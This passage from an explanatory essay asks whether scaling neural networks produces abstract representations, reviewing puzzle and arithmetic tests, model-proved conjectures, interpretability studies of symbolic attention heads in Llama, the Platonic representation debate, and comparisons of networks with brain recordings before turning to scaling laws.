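Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a scrambled alphabet also tests counting, because the solver has to work out positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time counted badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection by asking the models which letter came next in the scrambled alphabet, and the models mostly answered correctly. The two sides agree more than it seems, because GPT-4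 could apparently find the relation but couldn't apply it reliably without help from the code, which served as a harness.

Arithmetic problems gave similar results. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to school problems. In one, they added that five of the kiwis somebody picked were smaller than average, and models often subtracted the five. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 32 percentage points. The accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell by 17.5 points, a smaller but still large drop.

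In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave reasoning models simple grid puzzles and asked for both the answer and the rule. When the grids were written as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended abstraction much less often than people's did and relied more on surface features, such as the numbers that stood for colors. When the grids were shown as pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but many of their rules were still right. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated the models' abstraction with text and underestimated it with pictures. However, a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer.

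All the models in those studies are now old, so their failures are little guide to how current models would do on altered problems.

Retests will also have to distinguish careless mistakes from failures to abstract. Suppose a model gets 97 percent of questions right on a single try, and a question now counts only if the model answers it correctly in five slightly different versions. If its mistakes fall at random, it will get all five right with probability

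0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

Occasional slips would then lower the score by 11 points, even if no version were harder for the model than the original. If the model were failing to abstract, it would instead get the same versions wrong every time.

### Proofs that nobody had found

Models do their best work in mathematics. OpenAI mentions in its post about the game scores that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem.

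The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its starting point without visiting any other point twice. According to the conjecture, every connected graph that stays connected after losing any one of its lines has a list of cycles that together use every line exactly twice.

A cube is an easy case. Its corners and edges form a graph, and the border of each face is a cycle. Every edge lies between two faces, so the six borders use each edge exactly twice. Most graphs have no such faces.

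The problem was open, so the model can't have copied a finished proof from its training data. A proof also has to hold for infinitely many graphs, and it is hard to see how anyone could find one without representing what those graphs have in common. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can use abstractions. The model may well have used techniques from earlier work, but applying a known technique to a problem it had never solved would still count as abstraction.

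According to Faisal, the organizers of ARC Prize think that the recent proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude, draw on the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. They also describe AI as able to work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has stated them formally. This is possible in mathematics because a model can check its attempts, so one success may follow a very large number of failures. A proof therefore shows that a model can reach an abstraction, but not how often it does.

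The proofs are even weaker evidence about the effect of size than the puzzles are. Isolating that effect would require giving the same problem to a smaller model with the same training and computing time. Success in mathematics is also not very closely related to success on puzzles. GPT-5.6 could prove the cycle double cover conjecture, yet it scored only 7.78 percent on games that people can finish without instructions.

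## Looking for abstract representations inside large models

A solved puzzle or a finished proof doesn't show how a model represented the problem. To find out, researchers record and change the model's internal activity, which requires access to its parameters. The leading developers keep their models' parameters private, so outsiders mostly study older open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

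### From syllables to roles and back

Researchers have traced one abstraction, the ABA rule, from start to finish. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, two complete examples of a rule and the start of a third. Written in syllables, a problem might be "ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe", and the right answer is "wo". The real problems used random tokens such as "iac", "ilege" and "ptest", so knowing which tokens usually go together did not help. The model got 95 percent right.

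According to Yang and colleagues, three groups of attention heads do the work:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, mark the role of each example's last syllable, as the heads in Li and Webb's small transformers did. In "ga ti ga" and "li na li", it is role A.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, look back at the last syllable of each finished example. Both times it filled role A, so these heads predict that role A comes next.
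3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, find the syllable that fills role A in the unfinished example, which is "wo".

Until the last stage, the model has predicted only a role, which works like a pointer in a computer program. Ordinary induction heads can't solve the problem, because they rely on an earlier occurrence of the current item and "fe" has not occurred before. The symbolic induction heads are different heads, and across the whole model, heads' symbolic and ordinary induction scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11).

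### Telling a role from a syllable

The last syllable of "ga ti ga" is both a "ga" and a filler of role A. A researcher who finds activity there needs some way to tell which of the two it represents. Yang and colleagues did this with pairs of prompts that differ in only one of these respects:

| What the pair isolates | Original prompt and answer | Source prompt and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe → wo | ti ga ga, na li li, fe wo → wo |
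| Syllables | ga ti ga, li na li, wo fe → wo | ga ti ga, li na li, fe wo → fe |

They ran the model on the source prompt, copied the activity of one attention head at one position, and pasted it into the same head while the model processed the original prompt.

In the pair of prompts that tests for roles, matching finished examples end in the same syllable, and "wo" is the right answer to both prompts. If a head represents syllables, pasting its activity should leave the answer unchanged. If it represents roles, the model should apply ABB to "wo fe" and answer "fe". Since "fe" is the wrong answer to both prompts, the pasted activity couldn't produce it by simply copying the other prompt's answer.

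Both prompts in the syllable pair follow ABA, so pasting a role doesn't change the answer, but pasting a syllable should change it from "wo" to "fe".

To measure the effect, the researchers used the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token:

effect = (fe − wo, after pasting) − (fe − wo, before pasting)

If "wo" leads by 4 points before and "fe" leads by 2 points after, the effect is 2 − (−4) = 6. Llama-3.1 70B has 5,120 attention heads, so some would show an effect by luck. Yang and colleagues therefore set the threshold high enough that the chance of even one false positive was below 5 percent.

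Roles had an effect in early layers at the end of each finished example, and again in middle layers at the end of the prompt. Syllables had an effect in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The three-stage account predicts this order.

### Does the model use what researchers find?

Yang and colleagues trained a decoder to distinguish ABA from ABB using the activity of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads, then tested it on problems with entirely different tokens. It was right more than 98 percent of the time. By itself, this result shows only that the rule can be decoded from the activity, since later layers might not use it.

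The pasting experiment shows that the activity can change the answer. The researchers also tested whether the model needs these heads by switching them off one after another, starting with those that had the largest effects. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead switched off the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model to get the same drop.

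The roles are not perfectly abstract. The researchers compared the activity for different prompts and checked whether it was more similar when the prompts shared a role or when they shared a token. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match with the expected pattern:

| Output of | Match with pattern for roles | Match with pattern for tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
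| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The symbol abstraction heads thus keep some information about which token they received. This isn't necessarily a defect, since the decoder's success suggests that part of their activity represents the rule the same way for all tokens. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses similarly approximate symbols.

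### The same circuit at other sizes

Yang and colleagues then looked for the circuit in 12 more models:

| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested | All three kinds of head? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million parameters | 1.5 billion | No, symbol abstraction heads are rare or missing |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 27 billion | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 72 billion | Yes |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 70 billion | Yes |

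With ten examples in the prompt, every model outside the GPT-2 family solved the problems almost perfectly. The GPT-2 models did poorly, and they had only a few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB.

The researchers suggest that the circuit may appear only above a certain scale of model or training data. Their results point more to the data, or to something else about how newer models are trained. Within the GPT-2 family, a twelvefold increase in parameters didn't produce the missing heads. Gemma-2 2B, which is five years newer but only slightly larger than the largest GPT-2, has them.

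Much smaller networks can also learn the rule if their training data suit it. Li and Webb's 530,000-parameter network had a high flip rate on ABA and ABB. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (Al-Saeedi and Härmä, 2025) found that a two-layer model could learn an abstract template. GPT-2 was therefore large enough to learn the rule.

Models above 2 billion parameters all get nearly every problem right, so the task is too easy to show whether a model with 70 billion parameters has more abstractions than one with 2 billion.

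### Beyond repeated syllables

A model may have the circuit and still fail the test. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* traced the three stages in three families of models and found them already working while the models were still inaccurate. One example is logically enough to tell ABA from ABB, but accuracy with one example was only 17 percent. It rose to 88 percent when Wessel pasted in activity from prompts with a different number of examples. The low score was therefore due to the heads having too little influence on the answer, not to a missing circuit. Their influence grew up to eightfold between one example and ten.

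Pasting also raised accuracy from 1 to 56 percent on prompts with no examples. These prompts contain no clue to the rule, so the rule must have come from the pasted activity. For the symbolic induction stage, pasting worked even between prompts with no tokens in common.

Yang and colleagues tried two harder kinds of problem on Llama-3.1 70B. One resembled the letter problems that Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3, and the other used words. A word prompt might be "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :", which calls for an opposite, or "impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy :", which calls for a synonym. The answer to both is "idle", so the researchers could again change the relation while keeping the answer the same.

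The same three stages appeared each time, but not always in the same heads. The heads that mattered for repeated tokens tended to matter for letters as well. With words, the overlap was low, and in some comparisons the heads that mattered most for one relation mattered less for another. The model seems to use one general strategy for all the relations, but with partly different heads for each.

Each of these problems takes a single step, whereas a proof or an unfamiliar game takes many and requires the model to decide which relations are worth looking for. The circuit may be one component of such reasoning, but nobody has shown that the circuit explains it.

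*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of abilities that appear in large models but not in small ones, adopts a demanding standard of evidence. To meet it, researchers must show that a compact internal mechanism accompanies the ability, that changing the mechanism changes the behavior, and that the mechanism explains the behavior without the details of individual parameters. An earlier catalogue lists 137 such abilities, and researchers have not yet tested most of them this way.

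### Concepts shared between languages

Another way to look for abstraction is to compare translations. The English word "small" and the French word "petit" share no letters. If both produce the same internal activity, the model represents something closer to their meaning than to their spelling.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that a larger Claude model shares more of its features across languages than a smaller one. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers have linked to a particular concept. The larger model shared more even though it had more room for a separate copy of each concept in every language. In Li and Webb's experiment, by contrast, the smaller network learned the general rule sooner, apparently because it had less room for separate copies.

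This is some of the most direct evidence that larger models contain more abstract representations. But it comes from comparing two commercial models, and differences in their training data, such as the amount of text in other languages, could also explain the result. Berti and colleagues list neurons that respond to a concept in any language among the structures that form in training without anyone designing them, so Claude is not the only model that shares concepts across languages.

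### The shape of written reasoning

One can treat a model's internal activity at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. As the model writes out its reasoning, the point moves and traces a path. Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, compared more than 25,000 such paths from two models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and counted how many dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation among the points:

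| Subject | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 501 | 274 |
| Science | 237 | 235 |
| Mathematics | 501 | 501 |

In law, the larger model's paths also ran in more similar directions. On a scale where 1 means all paths go the same way, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.94. In programming, the main change was that the paths separated into clearer groups, which Anderson interprets as distinct strategies. He concludes that scale changes the internal shape of reasoning in some subjects but not in others.

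The compression in law could be a sign of abstraction, because a model that represents what legal arguments have in common needs fewer dimensions than one that treats each case separately. But a model that writes the same standard phrases in every answer would also need fewer dimensions. Without an intervention, we can't tell from the number of dimensions which explanation is right.

The lack of change in mathematics is just as ambiguous. The number 501 appears three times in the table, so it looks like an upper limit of the measurement, which could hide a real change. The models also belong to different versions of Llama, so the nearly ninefold difference in size is not the only difference between them.

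### Do stronger models come to agree?

If different networks all learn what the world's objects and events have in common, they should end up representing them similarly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data for different purposes are indeed converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. The paper treats text and images as two kinds of shadow.

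Their main measure compares neighbors. Take a set of Wikipedia pictures with captions, and give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each item i, list the k items whose activity is most similar in the vision model, N_V(i), and do the same in the language model, N_L(i). The agreement for that item is the share of neighbors that appear on both lists:

agreement(i) = |N_V(i) ∩ N_L(i)| / k

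If k is 10 and two neighbors appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.2. The overall score is the average for all items.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of tasks had representations more similar to one another than those that did badly. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations resembled those of vision models, even though it had learned from text alone.

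Huh and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that small networks may be too small to represent the best solution, so each learns a different, worse one, while large networks can all learn the same best solution. This assumes that training finds the best solution once a network is large enough to represent it, which is the learnability claim again. Another explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so more varied training leaves fewer representations that a network could learn. The cause would then be the variety of tasks rather than size. The data can't separate these two explanations because stronger models usually have both more parameters and more varied training.

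### What the critics found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with size even when two networks have nothing in common. One reason is width. Measures that compare all the similarities in a set at once, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), have a chance level that grows roughly in proportion to

d / n

where d is the number of units in a layer and n is the number of items compared. The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 chances for a lucky match, and deeper models offer more.

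To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and measured how high the best score got by luck. They then counted only the part of the real score above that level. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are close together but not on how far apart they are.

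Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pictures with captions, so the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, the two models can make different but sensible choices, with a vision model finding a car in the same pose and a language model finding a caption about the same make of car.

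Agreement between one vision model and one language model, measured with ten neighbors, fell from 0.135 in the original set to 0.008 among 15 million items. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. Longer captions raised agreement only up to a point, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole difference.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the upward trend has continued. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the newer models no longer followed the older models' trend, and their agreement with vision models leveled off. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by tests closer to predicting ordinary text.

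*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the studies disagree largely because they set different standards. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are roughly the closest 1 percent, while ten out of 15 million are the closest 1 in 1.5 million. At least part of the collapse therefore comes from comparing at a finer scale. Agreement stays stable when the number of neighbors grows with the set, as Koepke and colleagues had themselves found.

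Shi and colleagues also question the correction for size. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), and they could predict the drop from properties of the individual models, without comparing any two. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether models converge on the same overall arrangement.

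One attempt to show such an arrangement mostly repeats the evidence about neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) joins all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length and finds that these trees become more similar as models get stronger. But Shi and colleagues calculated that about 88 percent of the links the trees share connect an item to its nearest neighbor.

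The criticisms weaken the idea of a single shared model of reality more than the idea that networks abstract. A caption and a photograph of a car have no raw data in common, so if two models both group them with other cars, each has found the category. The models arrange individual cars differently, but this isn't a failure of abstraction, because a photograph shows the car's pose, which a caption often omits.

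This is also a fairly undemanding kind of abstraction, because grouping similar things doesn't require a network to keep roles separate from their fillers. Two models could have all the same neighbors for "dog" and "cat" without distinguishing "dogs chase cats" from "cats chase dogs". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that matching structure doesn't establish what the activity represents, and suggests studying how models use that activity in tasks.

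### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) challenges the belief that better performance must come from better internal representations. The paper compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its color, and running it on every point produces the whole picture. Each unit inside the network also has a value at every point, so researchers can display the unit's activity as a picture and see how the network builds up the skull.

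One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary procedure changed the networks' connections and gradually added units. Kumar and colleagues trained the other network by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull.

The pictures were the same, but the units were organized very differently. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization fractured and entangled. In a fractured network, several unrelated parts do what one could do. It might draw the left and right halves of a face separately, where a better network would represent symmetry once and use it for both. In an entangled network, things that ought to be independent affect each other, so changing a person's hair color also changes the leaves in the background.

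The Picbreeder network had much less of either problem. When the researchers varied connection strengths, networks like it were far better at changing one underlying concept at a time.

Like the memorized table of syllables, a fractured network gets the right answers without representing what they have in common. Unlike with the table, no test of the network's output could reveal this, because the skull already shows its output for every possible input. Kumar and colleagues worry that large models have the same hidden flaw. A model might, for instance, have one mechanism for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics, so improving one would not improve the other. They expect the harm to appear mainly where training data are sparse, such as at the edge of human knowledge.

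The paper's evidence about large models is only an analogy. A network that draws one skull trains on every point it will have to color, so it never has to generalize and gains little from learning symmetry. A language model, however, constantly receives new text. In Li and Webb's experiments, varied data led networks to learn a general mechanism, and the circuit in Llama uses the same heads to handle arbitrary tokens. The separate heads for different word relations could be a mild case of fracture, or the relations may be different enough to need them. Since the paper appeared, models have also proved open conjectures such as cycle double cover, which would be surprising if fracture severely limited them at the edge of knowledge.

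The skull experiment compares two ways of producing a network, so it doesn't test the effect of size. But it shows that two networks can behave identically while only one has a well-organized representation. So a larger model's higher scores are not enough to show that its representations have become more abstract.

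## Comparing models of different sizes with brain recordings

If enlarging a network were enough to make it work like a brain, larger networks should match recordings of brain activity more closely. Researchers have tested this with hundreds of networks. Most of their comparisons use recordings from people or monkeys looking at pictures or listening to stories. Fewer experiments have looked for abstraction itself in the activity of neurons.

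### A rule that reverses without warning

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained two monkeys on a task with a hidden rule. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images. The correct response was to release a button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct response to every image reversed without warning. The researchers call each set of four correct responses a context.

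Once the monkeys had discovered that the response to one image had changed, they usually responded correctly to the images they had not yet seen in the new context. A monkey that learned each image separately would have to relearn all four responses after every reversal, so these monkeys had apparently learned that the four responses change together. Nothing in the images marks them as belonging to one context or the other, so a brain that represents the context has to group cases that don't look alike.

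The researchers recorded from 1,378 neurons while the monkeys worked. Of these, 629 were in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the rest were in two areas of the prefrontal cortex.

### Training a decoder on half the cases

A linear decoder could identify a monkey's context from these neurons, but that isn't enough to show abstraction. Even if each combination of image and context produced an unrelated pattern of activity, like entries in a memorized table, a decoder could still learn which patterns belong to which context.

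Bernardi and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, cross-condition generalization. They trained the decoder on some conditions and tested it on others. For example, they might train it to distinguish the contexts using only images that earned a reward, then test it on images that didn't.

Here is an invented example with two neurons. Each pair of numbers shows how often the first and second neuron fire:

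| Condition | Abstract arrangement | Arrangement that is not abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward | 2, 6 | 2, 5 |
| Context 2, reward | 6, 8 | 8, 5 |
| Context 1, no reward | 4, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Context 2, no reward | 8, 4 | 5, 8 |

In the abstract arrangement, a decoder trained on the two rewarded conditions learns to answer "context 2" when

2 × (neuron 1) + (neuron 2) > 15

The rewarded and unrewarded conditions both give 10 and 20, so the decoder gets the unrewarded conditions right without having trained on them.

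In the other arrangement, only neuron 1 distinguishes the contexts when there is a reward. The decoder learns to answer "context 2" when neuron 1 fires more than five times. Without a reward, neuron 1 fires exactly five times in both contexts, so the decoder performs at chance. A decoder trained on all four conditions could tell the contexts apart by checking whether the two neurons together fire more than 10 times.

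The two arrangements differ in the geometry of the activity. Moving from context 1 to context 2 always adds (4, 2) in the abstract arrangement, but in the other it adds either (6, 0) or (0, 6), depending on the case.

Just before each image appeared, the context passed this test in all three brain areas. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still identify the context from one prefrontal area about 90 percent of the time, but cross-condition generalization there fell to chance. The abstract arrangement also seems to matter for behavior. When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalization was lower in all three areas, but the accuracy of ordinary decoding did not change significantly.

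The decoder was tested on conditions it had not been trained on, but the monkeys had practiced all of them many times. Bernardi and colleagues also acknowledge that a monkey could do the task using a very large table of possible trial sequences.

### The same geometry in people

In 2024 Hristos Courellis and colleagues published a similar experiment with 17 people with epilepsy. Doctors had placed electrodes in the patients' brains to locate the source of their seizures, which let the researchers record from more than 3,000 neurons. Patients saw pictures, such as a car or a piece of fruit, and learned by trial and error whether to press the left or right button for each. Then the correct button for every picture switched. *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, compares this to flying from New York to London and having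 to look right before crossing any road, even an unfamiliar one.

*The shape of our thoughts*, a summary by the researchers, reports that the context passed the cross-condition test when patients inferred the switch. Of the six brain areas recorded, only the hippocampus showed this. In the monkeys, prefrontal areas had shown it too. The monkeys had trained far longer, which may or may not explain the difference.

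Patients who learned the rules from spoken instructions developed much the same geometry as those who worked them out themselves. In both groups the geometry appeared as they learned, with no change in brain size. The hippocampus may use this kind of geometry more widely. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied people chasing prey in a video game and linked the geometry of hippocampal activity to generalization across positions and directions of gaze.

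### Networks that form it as well

Very small artificial networks can develop this geometry. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 100 units to classify pictures of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. An ordinary decoder could read all 35 divisions from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two used in training passed the cross-condition test. The researchers also trained a network by trial and reward on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, and it often, though not always, represented the hidden context abstractly.

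The number of tasks a network learns may matter more than its size. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) trained networks to classify stimuli that varied in five properties. For a berry, these might include color and shape. With one task, the network's activity collapsed onto a single line that represented little except the answer. With two tasks, the activity started to become abstract, and it was fully abstract when there were at least as many tasks as properties. Adding tasks is a form of data diversity, which also helped networks learn rules in the controlled experiments with syllables and modules.

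Zeng and Wang (2026) turned the reversal task into text in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. The model receives an invented word such as "baf" or "zir", answers "left" or "right", and is told how much money it has won. At some point, all the correct answers reverse. In sessions where a model inferred the switch, it answered correctly about 80 percent of the time on the trial after its first mistake, compared with over 90 percent for people. In those sessions, its internal activity was arranged similarly to activity in the hippocampus.

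People inferred the switch in a much larger share of sessions than the models did. Among models from the Llama and Qwen families, that share rose with size (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of the number of parameters). This is evidence that larger models of those generations were better at a task that calls for abstraction, although the models may also have differed in ways other than size.

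Zeng and Wang also produced the improvement without adding parameters. They trained a model with an extra objective that pushed the activity in its higher layers toward the abstract arrangement, and sessions with successful inference became 2.7 times as common. So this arrangement probably helps a model infer the switch, and a network can be large enough to have it but still not develop it in ordinary training.

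### Scoring a network against a brain

The experiments on hidden contexts look for one particular arrangement. Most comparisons of networks with brains instead measure how well a network's activity predicts a brain's activity, whatever either of them represents. The usual procedure is this:

1. Show the same pictures to an animal and to the network, and record the activity of both.
2. Using most of the pictures, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best predicts each neuron's response.
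3. Use that weighted sum to predict the responses to the remaining pictures, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the recordings.
4. Divide the result by the highest correlation that noise in the recordings allows.

The last step is necessary because a neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next. If this noise limits any prediction to a correlation of 0.8 and the network reaches 0.4, its score is 0.5.

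### Behavior and brain activity part ways

*Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) is the most thorough test of size. Gokce and Schrimpf evaluated over 600 object-recognition networks, most of which they had trained from scratch. The networks came from several families, and versions of one design ranged from a sixteenth to four times its usual width. Some networks trained on a single picture per category and others on more than a million pictures in total.

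They compared each network with recordings from four areas along the route that visual information takes through a monkey's brain. They also compared behavior by checking whether networks and primates confused the same objects with one another. With C for the amount of training computation, in units of 10¹³ operations, the best-fitting curves were

behavior score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

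| Training computation | Behavior score | Neural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ operations | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ operations | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.48 |

A thousandfold increase in computation thus brings behavior much closer to a perfect match but barely changes the match with neurons. A perfect score for behavior is still far off, since even a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations by the same curve. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

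Extra parameters helped less than extra data. When the researchers enlarged the networks and kept the full set of training pictures, they estimated a limit of 0.44, slightly below their estimate of 0.46 to 0.48 for larger datasets. The best use of ten times as much computation would be about five times as much data and twice as many parameters.

A network's design mattered most when data were scarce. Convolutional networks matched the recordings fairly well before any training. Vision transformers matched them less well at first and caught up only after training on much more data.

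The plateau also appears in other recordings. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) repeated the analysis with eight datasets in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*. Some datasets were recorded with electrodes in monkeys, and others were recorded in people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, or with sensors outside the head. Scores leveled off in all eight as training grew, and adding parameters stopped helping sooner than adding data did.

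However, the measurements may account for part of the limit. When the researchers used more recordings to fit the weighted sums, scores rose steadily, and for four of the eight datasets the fitted curves head toward a perfect score. If too few recordings are available, the weighted sum will be inaccurate and a better network may not score higher, so the plateau is weaker evidence of a limit in the networks themselves.

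The researchers also trained networks directly on brain recordings. For one small vision transformer, this raised the average score for similarity to the brain from 0.529 to 0.535 but lowered object recognition accuracy from 78.3 to 76.9 percent.

### Language models keep improving, with a complication

With language, larger models usually predict brain activity better. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) found that large language models predicted fMRI recordings up to 15 percent better than small ones. Predictions also improved with more fMRI data from each listener, as in the vision study.

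*fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (2024) compared 28 models and found that scores generally rose with size within a family. However, OPT, an older family, did worse than newer ones such as Mistral and Qwen. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) compared models that were trained the same way on the same data and differed only in size. The larger ones matched brain activity better and came closer to the brain's timing, with a correlation of 0.87 between the timing score and the logarithm of model size.

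This is better evidence for an effect of size than most comparisons of large models offer. But a larger model also has wider layers, which alone can raise its score. The smallest GPT-2 represents each token with 768 numbers, while Llama-3.1 70B uses 8,192, which gives the weighted sum more than ten times as many inputs. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same width and design, and counted only the trained model's improvement over the untrained one. By that measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

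In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, untrained models predicted brain activity very poorly, so training clearly matters. But the extra benefit of a large model could still come from either what it has learned or its width. To find out which, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with untrained models on a set of models that differ only in size.

### Abstract patterns and brain waves

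Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, used a task that requires people to work out a new rule, which listening to a story does not. Twenty-five people completed sequences of icons that followed patterns such as ABCDDCBA or ABBACDDC. The researchers tracked their eye movements and recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). Eight language models received the same sequences with words in place of icons.

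The three largest models, with about 70 billion parameters each, got between 75 and 82 percent right, close to the human average of 83 percent. The average for all eight models was 41 percent.

To compare brains with models, the researchers measured how differently each system responded to every pair of patterns. Eight patterns make 28 pairs, which gives one list of 28 numbers for people and another for each model. The two lists can be compared directly, without fitting a weighted sum, so a wide model doesn't gain from having more numbers to fit. At the front of the head, the average correlation between the lists was 0.61 while people inspected the sequences and 0.02 while they rested before a trial.

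Even the models that did badly at the task matched the EEG recordings to some extent, and ranking the models by this match gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. The larger models' greater success therefore didn't depend on matching the recordings more closely.

One explanation is that the small models represent the patterns but can't use them to choose an answer, as with the partly silent circuits that Wessel found. Another is that the match reflects something simpler than the whole pattern, such as the number of immediate repetitions. ABBACDDC contains two and ABCDDCBA only one. People and models might both respond to that difference without representing how the first half of a sequence relates to the second.

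### Similar activity, different methods

The same doubt applies to scores for language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi et al., 2024) argues against relying too heavily on them. Simple features of a text, such as sentence length or word frequency, can raise a model's score. The brain responds to these features and a language model represents them, so the model can predict brain activity even if the two share no abstractions. Researchers can guard against this by first predicting brain activity from the simple features alone, then counting only how much the model improves the prediction.

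A more basic problem is that both systems may represent the same abstraction but compute it by different methods. For example, one program might sort a list of names by repeatedly swapping neighboring names, while another splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Given the same list, snapshots of the two programs' lists would match perfectly at the start and end, but almost everything in between would be different.

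Brain comparisons often blur those intermediate steps. Gokce and colleagues, for example, average the electrode recordings over time. They acknowledge that better prediction alone doesn't establish that a network and a brain share a mechanism, and Pinier and colleagues don't claim a shared mechanism for their models either.

A poor match with brain recordings is also limited evidence about abstraction, because a network may represent what different cases have in common in an arrangement that no brain uses. The plateau in vision is evidence that larger networks of the current kind won't become much more like the visual cortex, but it is weak evidence that they will stop getting better at abstraction. The networks' behavior kept improving after their neural scores had nearly stopped rising.

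Intervening on both the network and the brain would be a stronger test. In a network, researchers could swap the activity for the two contexts, as Li and Webb did with roles. Doing the same in a person's hippocampus would require controlling thousands of neurons separately, which the electrodes in these patients cannot do.

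## What scaling curves can and cannot reveal

Many people who expect larger networks to abstract rely on scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the loss of networks of different sizes. These curves are regular enough that developers use them to plan their most expensive training runs. But loss measures how well a network predicts text, regardless of the method it uses.

### The law of 2020 and its revisions

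Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When the networks had plenty of text to learn from, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

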